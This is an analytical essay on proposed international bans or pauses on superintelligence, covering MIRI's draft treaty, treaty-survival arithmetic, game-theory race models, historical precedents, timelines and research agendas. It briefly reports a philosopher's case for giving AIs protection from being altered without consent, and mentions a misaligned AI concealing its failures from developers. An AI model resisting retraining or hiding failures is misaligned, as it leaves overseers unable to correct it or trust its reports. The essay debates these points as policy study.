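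The draft also forbids research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train it on scattered computers, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred people are essential to building the most capable models. But tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

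A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression. A state could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain a possible target.

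The council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country spy on the other with satellites and other remote methods, and by allowing a state with credible evidence to act alone and face a review afterwards. Between the two leading powers, the agreement would ultimately depend on each fearing what the other might do. That fear might be enough, but the strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents were against Iraq and Iran, neither of which could reply with nuclear weapons.

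Scher and colleagues thought the draft would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warned that every further advance in AI would make it less so. It focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Once models can do that, inspectors also have to check what people use them for, which is far more intrusive and may not be possible. AI systems now help to build their successors, so a treaty negotiated in 2027 would probably need controls on use from the start.

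### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose a ban has the same probability h of failing in each year, where failing means that somebody builds superintelligence or that governments abandon the ban. The chance that it survives T years is

(1 − h)^T.

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | under 1% |
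| 2% | 67% | 13% | under 0.01% |

A ban with a 1% risk of failing each year is a good way to delay superintelligence by 20 years, but it is more likely than not to fail within 69 years, so it is a poor way to prevent superintelligence permanently. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a ban would need a yearly risk of about 0.1%. To have the same chance of lasting a millennium, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

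Nobody can measure h in advance, but past treaties give a rough idea. Scher and colleagues draw on six arms agreements of indefinite duration: the treaties on outer space, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons, missile defence and intermediate-range missiles. Their years in force add up to about 256. Two of them ended, after about 30 years each, when the United States withdrew. That is one ending per 128 treaty-years, or about 0.8% a year. The sample is tiny and not random. The total also includes any years in which states secretly broke a treaty, so the yearly risk might well be higher for a ban that a single successful violation would defeat.

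The yearly risk of the ban failing could rise or fall. If it began at 2% and fell by a twentieth every year, as people grew used to the ban and inspectors got better at their work, the ban would have about a 67% chance of lasting forever. If it began at 1% and rose by a tenth every year, the ban would have a 56% chance of surviving 20 years, compared with 82% if the risk stayed at 1%. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need a strong treaty that also becomes harder to break over time.

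*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) says that, strictly speaking, the non-existence of superintelligence "would be the only absolute guarantee" of safety. This is true, but a law against superintelligence doesn't guarantee that it will never exist. That would take a freeze that covers every country and never ends, which requires h to be zero. Sekatskaya, a philosopher, thinks the only realistic solution is a contract in which advanced AIs receive legal rights, including protection from being altered without their consent, and cooperate because they benefit. She rejects permanent control of a superintelligence because people could not forever anticipate the moves of something faster and cleverer than they are.

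But a contract can fail too. A superintelligence that no longer needed people might stop benefiting from it, and by then people would have promised not to retrain the system. Her argument is a good reason not to think of a ban as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a ban with a 1% yearly risk is worse than a contract whose yearly risk nobody knows.

### Cheaper training

The most predictable threat to a ban is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third every year. A model that took 10^25 operations would then take

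10^25 / 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20

after ten years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about three hours. To keep the same protection as before, inspectors would have to monitor anything with more than 1/59,000 of the computing power of those 16 chips, which would include an ordinary smartphone. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think that it would be wrong to do so in any case.

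Estimates of the rate vary considerably. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the operations required halve about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In early 2025 Amodei guessed about four times. After ten years, the slow end of Ho's range would reduce 10^25 operations to about 3 × 10^22, which the draft would still monitor, and the fast end would reduce them to 6 × 10^17. All these figures describe a period when companies were spending heavily on the problem. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the operations needed about sevenfold, and another such invention could undermine a treaty with little warning.

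A ban on research would slow the fall because most improvements come from paid teams that share ideas and test them in large training runs. Without salaries, journals and big clusters, fewer people would look for improvements, and those who found one would struggle to test it at scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If so, someone with a few hidden chips would benefit less than the threefold figure suggests.

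Even slower progress would add up over decades. Suppose a research ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2. After ten years, the 10^25 operations would shrink only to 1.6 × 10^24, so the draft's limits would hardly need changing. After 50 years, they would be down to about 10^21, below the level at which developers must report what they are training. There must be a floor, because learning always takes some computing, but nobody knows where it is. A government that wants a ban to last 20 years can reasonably hope to keep ahead of this trend, but one that wants a permanent ban has to hope that the floor is high or keep lowering its thresholds.

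### Whether states would keep their word

Critics of a moratorium often argue that each state does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, so no promise to stop would hold. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this with a simple model. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and any superintelligence it goes on to build is certain to be safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The payoffs are:

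- 1 for a state that wins safely.
- 1 − W for a state whose rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, and if it is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- −C for both states if the winner loses control.

Each state's chance of winning also depends on the size of the lead and on how unpredictable the contest is.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and the contest is fairly predictable. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is then better if C is above about 1.6, which means that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. But a state whose rival is already racing needs a stronger reason to pause, because pausing would probably hand over victory without removing the danger. Only above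 about 8.9 does it pay to pause regardless. Roussel and colleagues name the resulting situations, and their formulas give these boundaries:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Stable outcomes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

In the middle range, each state wants to pause if it expects the other to. Inspections would be most useful here, since they could give each state a reason to expect the other to pause. A large lead creates a fourth situation, Subversion. If the frontrunner would win an even contest 95% of the time, it can accept a pause, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

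Restraint becomes easier when winning matters less: lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the first boundary from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the unpredictability of the contest reduces it by the same amount. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 15%, racing seems safer and restraint becomes harder, with the boundary rising to 2.9.

The model shows that racing need not always be the better choice. Whether governments are anywhere near the boundary depends on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing stronger, citing polls, warnings from scientists, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that same year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

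Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states choose repeatedly, have more than one rival and are run by politicians who must win elections. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, though neither fact affects the algebra. More important for a permanent ban, somebody builds superintelligence in every outcome of the model, and a state that pauses gives up speed but keeps its chance of the prize.

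Under a permanent ban, both states would give up the prize, and a state that broke the ban alone would be sure to win. If Q is the value of a world without superintelligence, on the same scale, keeping the ban is better for a state when Q is at least 0.85 − 0.15C. If Q is 0.5, as much as each state expects from a mutual pause, C has to be above 2.3 instead of 1.6. If a world without superintelligence seems no better than losing the race, C has to be above 5.7. Governments that valued the present world highly enough would find a permanent ban as easy to keep as a pause, so the argument about whether safe superintelligence is worth having also affects whether a ban could last.

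### Why earlier bans held or failed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the closest model for MIRI's draft. It has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 facilities with inspectors, seals and more than 1,400 cameras. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but nine have them today. The treaty has worked fairly well because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make and inspectors can measure them, and because both superpowers wanted few nuclear states. The superpowers also offered many other countries protection and kept their own bombs, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the strongest states to give up the most.

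The world can live with another nuclear state, but Scher and colleagues insist that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to meet that standard early on. India, which never signed it, tested a nuclear device in 1974, four years after the treaty took effect. North Korea joined, left, and tested a bomb in 2006 despite sanctions.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly enlarged its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned of its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposed text. Parties still meet every five years, but they mostly agree on non-binding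 measures. Most countries have probably obeyed the convention anyway, since germs make unreliable weapons and a government that used them would be widely hated. Governments would probably be more tempted to break a ban on superintelligence, because one that worked as intended would be much more useful to them than biological weapons.

The scientists who paused some work on recombinant DNA in 1974 did so without a treaty. They were few, most depended on public grants, and they expected to resume within a year or so. The guidelines from their conference at Asilomar kept the most dangerous experiments off limits, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, but let most of the field continue. This precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants a short halt to agree on rules, but it is weak evidence about a halt that researchers expect to outlast their careers.

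Human reproductive cloning looks more like a permanent ban. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and 30 years later no human clone has been confirmed. Hardly anybody wants to clone a person, since most attempts would fail, the child might be ill, and a country that succeeded would be no richer or stronger. Enforcement can't be the main explanation, because the United Nations declaration against cloning, adopted in 2005, is not binding, and the United States has no federal law against human reproductive cloning. Researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that disapproval and lack of demand now do more than technical difficulty to prevent human cloning.

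Sceptics object that no technology that was powerful, profitable and useful in war has ever been effectively banned. Defenders of a moratorium sometimes cite CFCs, the profitable chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that governments phased out because they damaged the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs to sell. Tool AI might be a similar substitute if it provided most of the benefits people want from superintelligence, though it would be a weaker one for a military that feared a rival was building superintelligence.

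### Belrose's objections

In 2023, Nora Belrose, who led work on interpreting neural networks at the research group EleutherAI, set out the best-known case against a halt. She thinks governments are unlikely to achieve a worldwide halt, and that it would be a mistake even if they could. Her objections therefore don't all assume the same kind of halt, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

Like Amodei, Belrose thinks alignment research needs capable models to experiment on. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers mostly theorised or ran toy experiments, and MIRI came to regard its own theoretical programme as a failure. Belrose expects a halt to bring back those conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test them. Her critics reply that the failure of theoretical work doesn't show that the experimental work that followed is succeeding. Training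 a chatbot to be polite, for example, may change its behaviour without changing its goals. Researchers also have better models to study now than in 2023, but a permanent ban would prevent them from ever getting better ones. This would matter much more to people who would accept superintelligence once research had met some condition than to people who never want it.

Belrose also expects that under a local halt, researchers would move to countries with looser rules or continue in secret, and the most law-abiding developers would lose their lead. She noted that the Chinese public was among the most optimistic about AI, which made Chinese participation look unlikely. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by cautious developers alone would fail, so they want a global agreement. One of Belrose's opponents in 2023 similarly argued that national limits should prepare the way for a treaty. Belrose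 answered that calling a halt a stop-gap doesn't ensure that a treaty will follow. Supporters of a unilateral pause still have no good answer to this, but the objection doesn't apply to a ban that starts only when the main rivals have signed.

Belrose's most important objection is that ending a halt could make AI much more capable in a sudden jump, as developers began using chips and algorithms that had improved in the meantime. Barnett also worries about this problem, called a compute overhang. Belrose thinks gradual progress is safer because people can notice problems in one generation of models and correct them before the next. A jump would skip the generations they could have learned from, and might give one developer or one AI a great deal of power before anybody could react.

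Governments could raise the limits in small steps instead of removing them all at once. MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms and chips and lets the council cap yearly chip production, so chips and technical progress would accumulate more slowly during the ban. If training efficiency tripled every year for ten years, each chip would become about 59,000 times as useful for training, compared with about six times if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.2 a year. The restrictions needed to keep the ban enforceable would therefore also make its end less dangerous.

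But this reply works only if the halt ends as planned. If a rival breaks the treaty or a new government withdraws, nobody will raise the limits step by step. A permanent ban has no planned ending, so it can end only by collapsing unless a later legislature repeals it carefully. The longer it had lasted, the larger the jump could be. Judged only by how long it lasts, a ban that fails after 60 years looks better than one that fails after ten, but if safety research had stopped in the meantime, people might be less prepared for what came next.

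### Surveillance and tyranny

Belrose's remaining objection is to a ban that works. She thinks enforcing one everywhere would probably require something like a world government, which might become a permanent tyranny, and she counts that as an existential catastrophe. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if the effort succeeded, compared with a 1% to 2% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. On those figures, a successful ban would be far more dangerous than misaligned AI. Someone who put the risk from AI at 20% would still have to reject the ban if they accepted her estimate for tyranny and thought the two outcomes equally bad.

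Her critics accept neither number. They point out that countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century through treaties and inspections, without creating a world government. Belrose conceded that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but thought it unlikely. MIRI's draft treaty falls between an ordinary treaty and a world government. It creates no army or police force and lets private companies keep their data centres, but it gives two governments a veto over the most advanced computing in the world, has them track where researchers work, and permits attacks on countries that never signed.

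Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, between one and ten people might control it. They add that governments already inspect reactors, restrict nuclear research and spy on their own citizens, and they propose to limit the new powers by defining them narrowly and sharing them among several states. Their comparison with an AI monopoly is fair, and Friederich's argument about obedient superintelligence supports it, but they compare a ban only with the worst way of building superintelligence. Someone who expected many companies to share control, or who trusted Amodei's plan for a slower and more closely supervised race, would not accept that a ban carried the smaller risk of tyranny.

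In the first few years of a ban, inspectors would mainly visit large data centres, and most people would never notice them. If training kept needing fewer chips, inspectors would have to check small clusters, then office computers, and eventually home computers. Research controls would also expand, because nobody could be allowed to publish new methods that reduced the number of chips needed. A government planning to stop after 20 years could decide in advance to inspect only data centres and accept that the ban would weaken toward the end. A government committed to a permanent ban would have to choose, perhaps several times, between letting it fail and monitoring more of its citizens.

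## What each goal implies about timelines

Whether it matters that bans tend to weaken with age depends on how long people need one to last. Three spans of time are involved:

- how long it would take somebody to build superintelligence if nothing slowed them down
- how long researchers need to make it safe
- how long a prohibition can hold

Suppose somebody could build superintelligence in 4 years, but making it safe takes 15. People who want to build it safely need the safety work to finish first, so they would be 11 years short. A conditional prohibition that held for 20 years would give researchers 24 years in all, which is enough if they need 15 but not if they need 30. A permanent ban doesn't depend on how long the safety work takes or whether it ever succeeds, but it has to hold forever, so a ban that collapsed after 20 years would have failed.

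The 4 years can be added to the 20 only if the prohibition also stops development. If a law banned only superintelligence itself and let companies keep improving weaker systems, they would use up the 4 years while the law was in force, and somebody could build superintelligence almost as soon as it ended. Even after a complete halt, better chips and algorithms might make the remaining time shorter than 4 years, which is the capability jump that Belrose fears. Under Kokotajlo's Plan A, governments would therefore destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal broke down. Without that precaution, he told Rodriguez and Cox, a renewed race might use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

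### When somebody could build it

The AI Futures Project expects the first span to be short. In its *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing to delay it. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, according to Fortune (2026).

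In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model of an earlier milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from how much AI already speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's estimates are that they work twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The wait is then

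5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to spring 2028. The result is less sensitive to the starting point than one might expect. Kokotajlo treats a present speed-up of 1.04, the low end of a study by the AI evaluator METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting there delays the milestone only until spring 2030. Starting from 2 again but with a doubling time of ten months gives early 2030.

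Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of the tasks AI can complete, give similar dates. The forecasters find this somewhat encouraging, but they guessed many of the inputs themselves, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. Their forecasts also change a good deal. Within three months, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), a shift about as large as the delay Amodei wants. An automated coder is not a superintelligence, so the forecast for the first span also depends on how quickly one would lead to the other.

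The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked its panellists when most of them would agree that AGI existed. Under its demanding definition, the system has to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it came, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047.

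These dates aren't forecasts of superintelligence. Outperforming nearly all professionals is easier than clearly outperforming everyone, so superintelligence might come later. But a company could have a superintelligence in its own data centre before it sold one, or before most of a panel agreed that AGI existed, and a prohibition would have to start before the company built it. The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. In April and May, its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

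The two groups disagree less about policy than their medians suggest. Multiplying the expert panel's figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is within the lifetime of a treaty signed now. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not predictions of what will happen if governments intervene. That assumption is right for measuring the first span, which is how long the world has if nobody slows down.

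### How long safety would take

Forecasters can extrapolate trends in AI capability, but nobody has a comparable trend for estimating how long it will take to align a superintelligence. Researchers can't measure how much of that work remains, so most estimates are opinions about how hard the problem is.

Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year. Developers might have to stop, reassess, and retrain a system with a different design several times on the way to superintelligence. They would also miss any failures that a misaligned AI concealed. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers that matched humans in ability and thought a hundred times as fast.

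In his more hopeful estimate, the first two spans are linked, because the fast part of the safety work can't begin until developers have AI systems as good as human researchers, and by then the developers are most of the way to superintelligence. Plan A deals with this by raising the limits on AI slowly during the early 2030s and pausing at the level of the best human experts. A conditional prohibition that stopped AI well below that level would leave most of the safety work to humans, so it might have to last much longer.

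Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that more time would be enough. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humanity could probably solve the problem in a hundred years if it could retry as often as it liked. Without retries, even three hundred years might produce a confident consensus on the wrong answer. Scholars believed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, the event that disproved the consensus might also kill everyone. If this is right, the second span has no reliable end date, because people could wrongly believe they had reached it.

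Amodei is far more optimistic about what "an extra year or two" of alignment work could do, though he does not say that alignment would be finished by then. He is describing how much delay is worth having. Someone who thought alignment would take 20 years could agree that the first two would be very valuable but disagree that two are enough.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI for safety research. He calculates that Amodei's proposed speed limit would provide much less than a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.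 The 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Amodei would let a regulator lengthen the waiting period substantially. But if the medians are roughly right, he needs much stronger measures to gain the year or two he values so highly.

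### How long to wait

A simple model shows how the second and third spans pull in different directions. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose a race to superintelligence has a 50% chance of ending well. Under a ban, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that building after T years would succeed with probability

1 − 0.5 × 0.9^T.

The ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, so it survives T years with probability 0.98^T. If it fails before then, the world goes back to the race and its 50% chance. Adding the two possibilities together gives

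total chance of success = 0.98^T × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9^T) + (1 − 0.98^T) × 0.5.

| Planned length of ban | Ban survives | Success if it survives | Total chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 96% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 years | 90% | 70% | 69% |
| 10 years | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| 17 years | 71% | 92% | 80% |
| 30 years | 55% | 98% | 76% |
| 50 years | 36% | nearly 100% | 68% |
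| 100 years | 13% | nearly 100% | 57% |

The total peaks at about 80% after 17 years. Until then, another year of research adds more safety than the risk of the ban collapsing takes away. After that, research has little risk left to remove, but the ban can still fail.

The first two years of a ban raise the chance of success by nine percentage points, which supports Amodei's view that a short delay is valuable. But that is less than a third of the gain from 17 years. For two years to halve the risk, research would have to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%. Even at that rate, the best length for the ban would be about eight years, so someone very optimistic about alignment research still has a reason to want more than two.

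A ban should be shorter if it is more likely to fail. If it had a 5% chance of failing each year, the best length would be about 11 years, and the chance of success would peak at 70%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the best length would be about 44 years, and the chance of success would peak at 97%. *Introducing Plan A* recommends a similar timescale for partly different reasons, saying that a deal with China should achieve its aims within a decade or two. America's START treaties with Moscow on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. One side might also hide 1.5% of its chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks could lead to runaway AI self-improvement after somewhat more than a decade.

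The decline after 17 years depends on a possibly too pessimistic assumption that everything researchers have learned is lost when the ban fails. If racing companies used all of that knowledge instead, a longer ban would always be safer, and one that nobody ever lifted deliberately would end in success about 92% of the time. The real outcome probably lies between these cases, because companies in a hurry would use the easy safety methods and skip some of the more demanding ones. A sudden jump in capability could also make the renewed race more dangerous than the original, but this changes the result less. If the chance of success after a collapse were 40% instead of 50%, the best length would fall only to about 16 years.

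The model also leaves out the harm of waiting. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts the people who die in the meantime, and the best delay in its models is usually much shorter.

If research never helps, building superintelligence has a 50% chance of success whether people do it now or in a century, so delay only gives them more years before they try it. With a constant 2% chance of failing each year, a ban planned for 17 years would last about 14 on average, while one with no planned end would last about 50. The longest ban is therefore best, and it's still best if the chance of building superintelligence successfully is close to zero, as Yampolskiy believes, or if a safe superintelligence isn't worth having. But if the yearly risk stays at 2%, even a ban meant to be permanent will eventually fail.

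Nobody knows in advance whether research will help, which favours a conditional prohibition over a moratorium of exactly 17 years. Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A is similarly flexible because it lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The advantage depends on whether certifiers can tell success from failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt when they warn of a wrong consensus. If research could never raise the chance of success above 70%, the best length in the model would still be 17 years, but the total would peak at only 62%. Certifiers who mistook 70% for 92% would lift the ban too soon, or lift a ban that should stay in place.

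### What people can undo

A more general argument for waiting, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that governments can lift a ban if they later find that it was too cautious. If people build superintelligence and find that they were reckless, they may have no second chance, because nobody can count on being able to switch off a system more capable than they are. When someone is unsure which of two choices is right and expects to learn more, it makes sense to prefer the one they can undo.

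Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 1, a catastrophe −1, and life without superintelligence 0. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 50% chance of being safe, and that in ten years researchers will know whether it would be. Building now is worth 0 on average, because the two outcomes cancel out. Waiting, then building only if it would be safe, is worth 0.5 on average, minus whatever people lose from the delay.

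But this assumes that governments would actually lift the ban after good news. Barnett's examples of temporary halts that became entrenched suggest they might not. *Introducing Plan A* makes a broader point, that a society which blocks technology too much can become trapped in pessimism, paranoia and zero-sum thinking, and find it almost impossible to escape. If k is the chance that good news would lead to the end of the ban, and p the chance that superintelligence would be safe, waiting is better when

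p × k > p − (1 − p).

With p at 50%, any chance of lifting the ban is enough to justify waiting. With p at 65%, k has to be above 46%, and with p at 90%, above 89%. Entrenchment is therefore a weak objection at even odds, but becomes serious for people who think superintelligence would probably be safe. The objection also weakens if a catastrophe would be much worse than a safe superintelligence would be good. Someone who valued catastrophe at −10 should wait even when p is 90%, however entrenched the ban might become.

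Unlike extinction, an entrenched ban could still be reversed, because it persists only while people keep supporting it, and a campaign, an election or a new generation could change that. But the deaths that occur during a ban can't be undone either.

The argument for waiting supports a conditional prohibition better than a permanent ban. On this argument, waiting is valuable because people might learn something and then act on it. Once they had learned all they could, or had decided never to build superintelligence no matter what they learned, keeping the option open would have no further value. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need another reason to keep it in place.

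### Short timelines and opposite plans

People who expect superintelligence within a few years use that expectation to support opposite plans. Lifland sees it as a reason to stop now. If making superintelligence safe takes many years and somebody could build it in two or three, only a slowdown or a prohibition can provide enough time. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

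Others conclude it is too late to stop. Plan A needs equipment to verify what happens inside data centres, which should take one or two years to prepare, according to *Introducing Plan A*. In the interview, a president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to pursue the deal, and Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. He and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%. Someone who thinks that estimate is about right or too high may spend the remaining time making the leading companies' systems safer, because those are the systems that will exist if negotiations fail.

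Amodei reaches a similar conclusion but is more hopeful. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, and believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Faster progress has therefore persuaded him to favor slowing down, though not stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this belief the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair because Amodei's plan depends on the second span being short, and the evidence on that span is the weakest of all.

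China makes it harder for either plan to get enough time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is less than Amodei's extra year or two. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so China would also slow down if the United States did. If he is right, the United States could gain more than seven months without a treaty, but he and Lifland still think a long slowdown needs one.

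According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project think people can't prevent superintelligence for good but can delay it until the world is ready. A supporter of a permanent ban can accept their forecast of the first span and their doubts about the second, and disagree only about the third.

If timelines are longer and superintelligence is not possible until 2050, researchers have more than 20 years to work on safety before a prohibition is needed, and diplomats have the same time to prepare one. But a ban that starts early could fail before it is needed. With a 2% yearly risk of failing, a ban that began in 2027 would have only about a 63% chance of still being in force in 2050.

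## How each goal changes the research agenda

Whether people have 4 years before somebody could build superintelligence or 20 more under a ban, they have to decide what to study. The table compares the research worth doing under each goal, and its last row lists work that supporters of every goal need.

| Goal | What the research has to deliver | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe superintelligence | A way to make a system more capable than any human do what its makers intend, ready before anybody builds one | Interpretability, oversight of systems that know more than their overseers, automated alignment research |
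| Conditional prohibition | A halt that holds, and a test that certifiers can rely on when they end it | The same alignment research, ways to judge whether it has succeeded, verification |
| Permanent ban | A prohibition that governments can enforce for generations, and substitutes good enough to keep people content with it | Verification, detection of hidden training, enforceable definitions, tool AI, lasting institutions |
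| All of these | Early warning of dangerous capabilities, and time to react | Capability evaluation, security against theft, emergency plans |

Researchers who hope for a safe superintelligence need methods that keep working once the AI is better than they are at everything, including alignment research. Developers now correct a model largely by judging its answers, which works only while somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Oversight researchers try to help people judge answers to questions they couldn't have answered alone, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's goals from the activity inside its network, so that they don't have to trust its answers. They can sometimes find internal features that correlate with particular inputs or outputs, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain confidently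 why a model made a particular choice. Automated alignment research would have AI do much of the work. Scher and colleagues say that early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would have a better chance but are more dangerous to build before anybody has solved it.

Supporters of a conditional prohibition want the same methods, but they also need a way to tell when those methods are good enough. Scher and colleagues suggest what leaders might require before lifting a halt: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving the problems it takes on, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build it. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The track record would be difficult to build under MIRI's draft agreement, which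 would forbid anyone to train the more capable models on which the field could show that its methods work.

A ban on AGI development could exempt a single secure and closely watched project, perhaps an international one like the physics laboratory CERN. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask what conditions would make such an exception safe. (Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, is not the Matthew Barnett who warned against a long pause.) Supporters of a permanent ban have no reason to study that question, and would probably see the exempt project as the most likely place for their ban to fail.

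A permanent ban needs inspectors who can find forbidden training however small and well hidden it becomes, but it doesn't need a theory of alignment. Barnett and Scher divide the inspection problem into questions an engineer could start on. What is the simplest equipment that would show that a large cluster isn't training a dangerous model, if its owner gives inspectors very little access? Which differences between training a model and running one are hard to fake? How long would China or North Korea need to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, depending on the state of its industry at the start? If a country had to use older factories, would its AI chips perform 1.3 times worse or 5 times worse? The answers to the last two questions determine the breakout time, which is how long a cheater needs to succeed after starting in earnest, and therefore how much warning everyone else gets.

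Other parts of the programme belong to lawyers and political scientists, who have to write definitions that a court can still apply to machines not yet conceived and work out how an agreement can survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher say only that the agreement has to be stronger than the nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. Surviving changes of government may be the hardest problem for a permanent ban, and better chips or cameras would do little to solve it.

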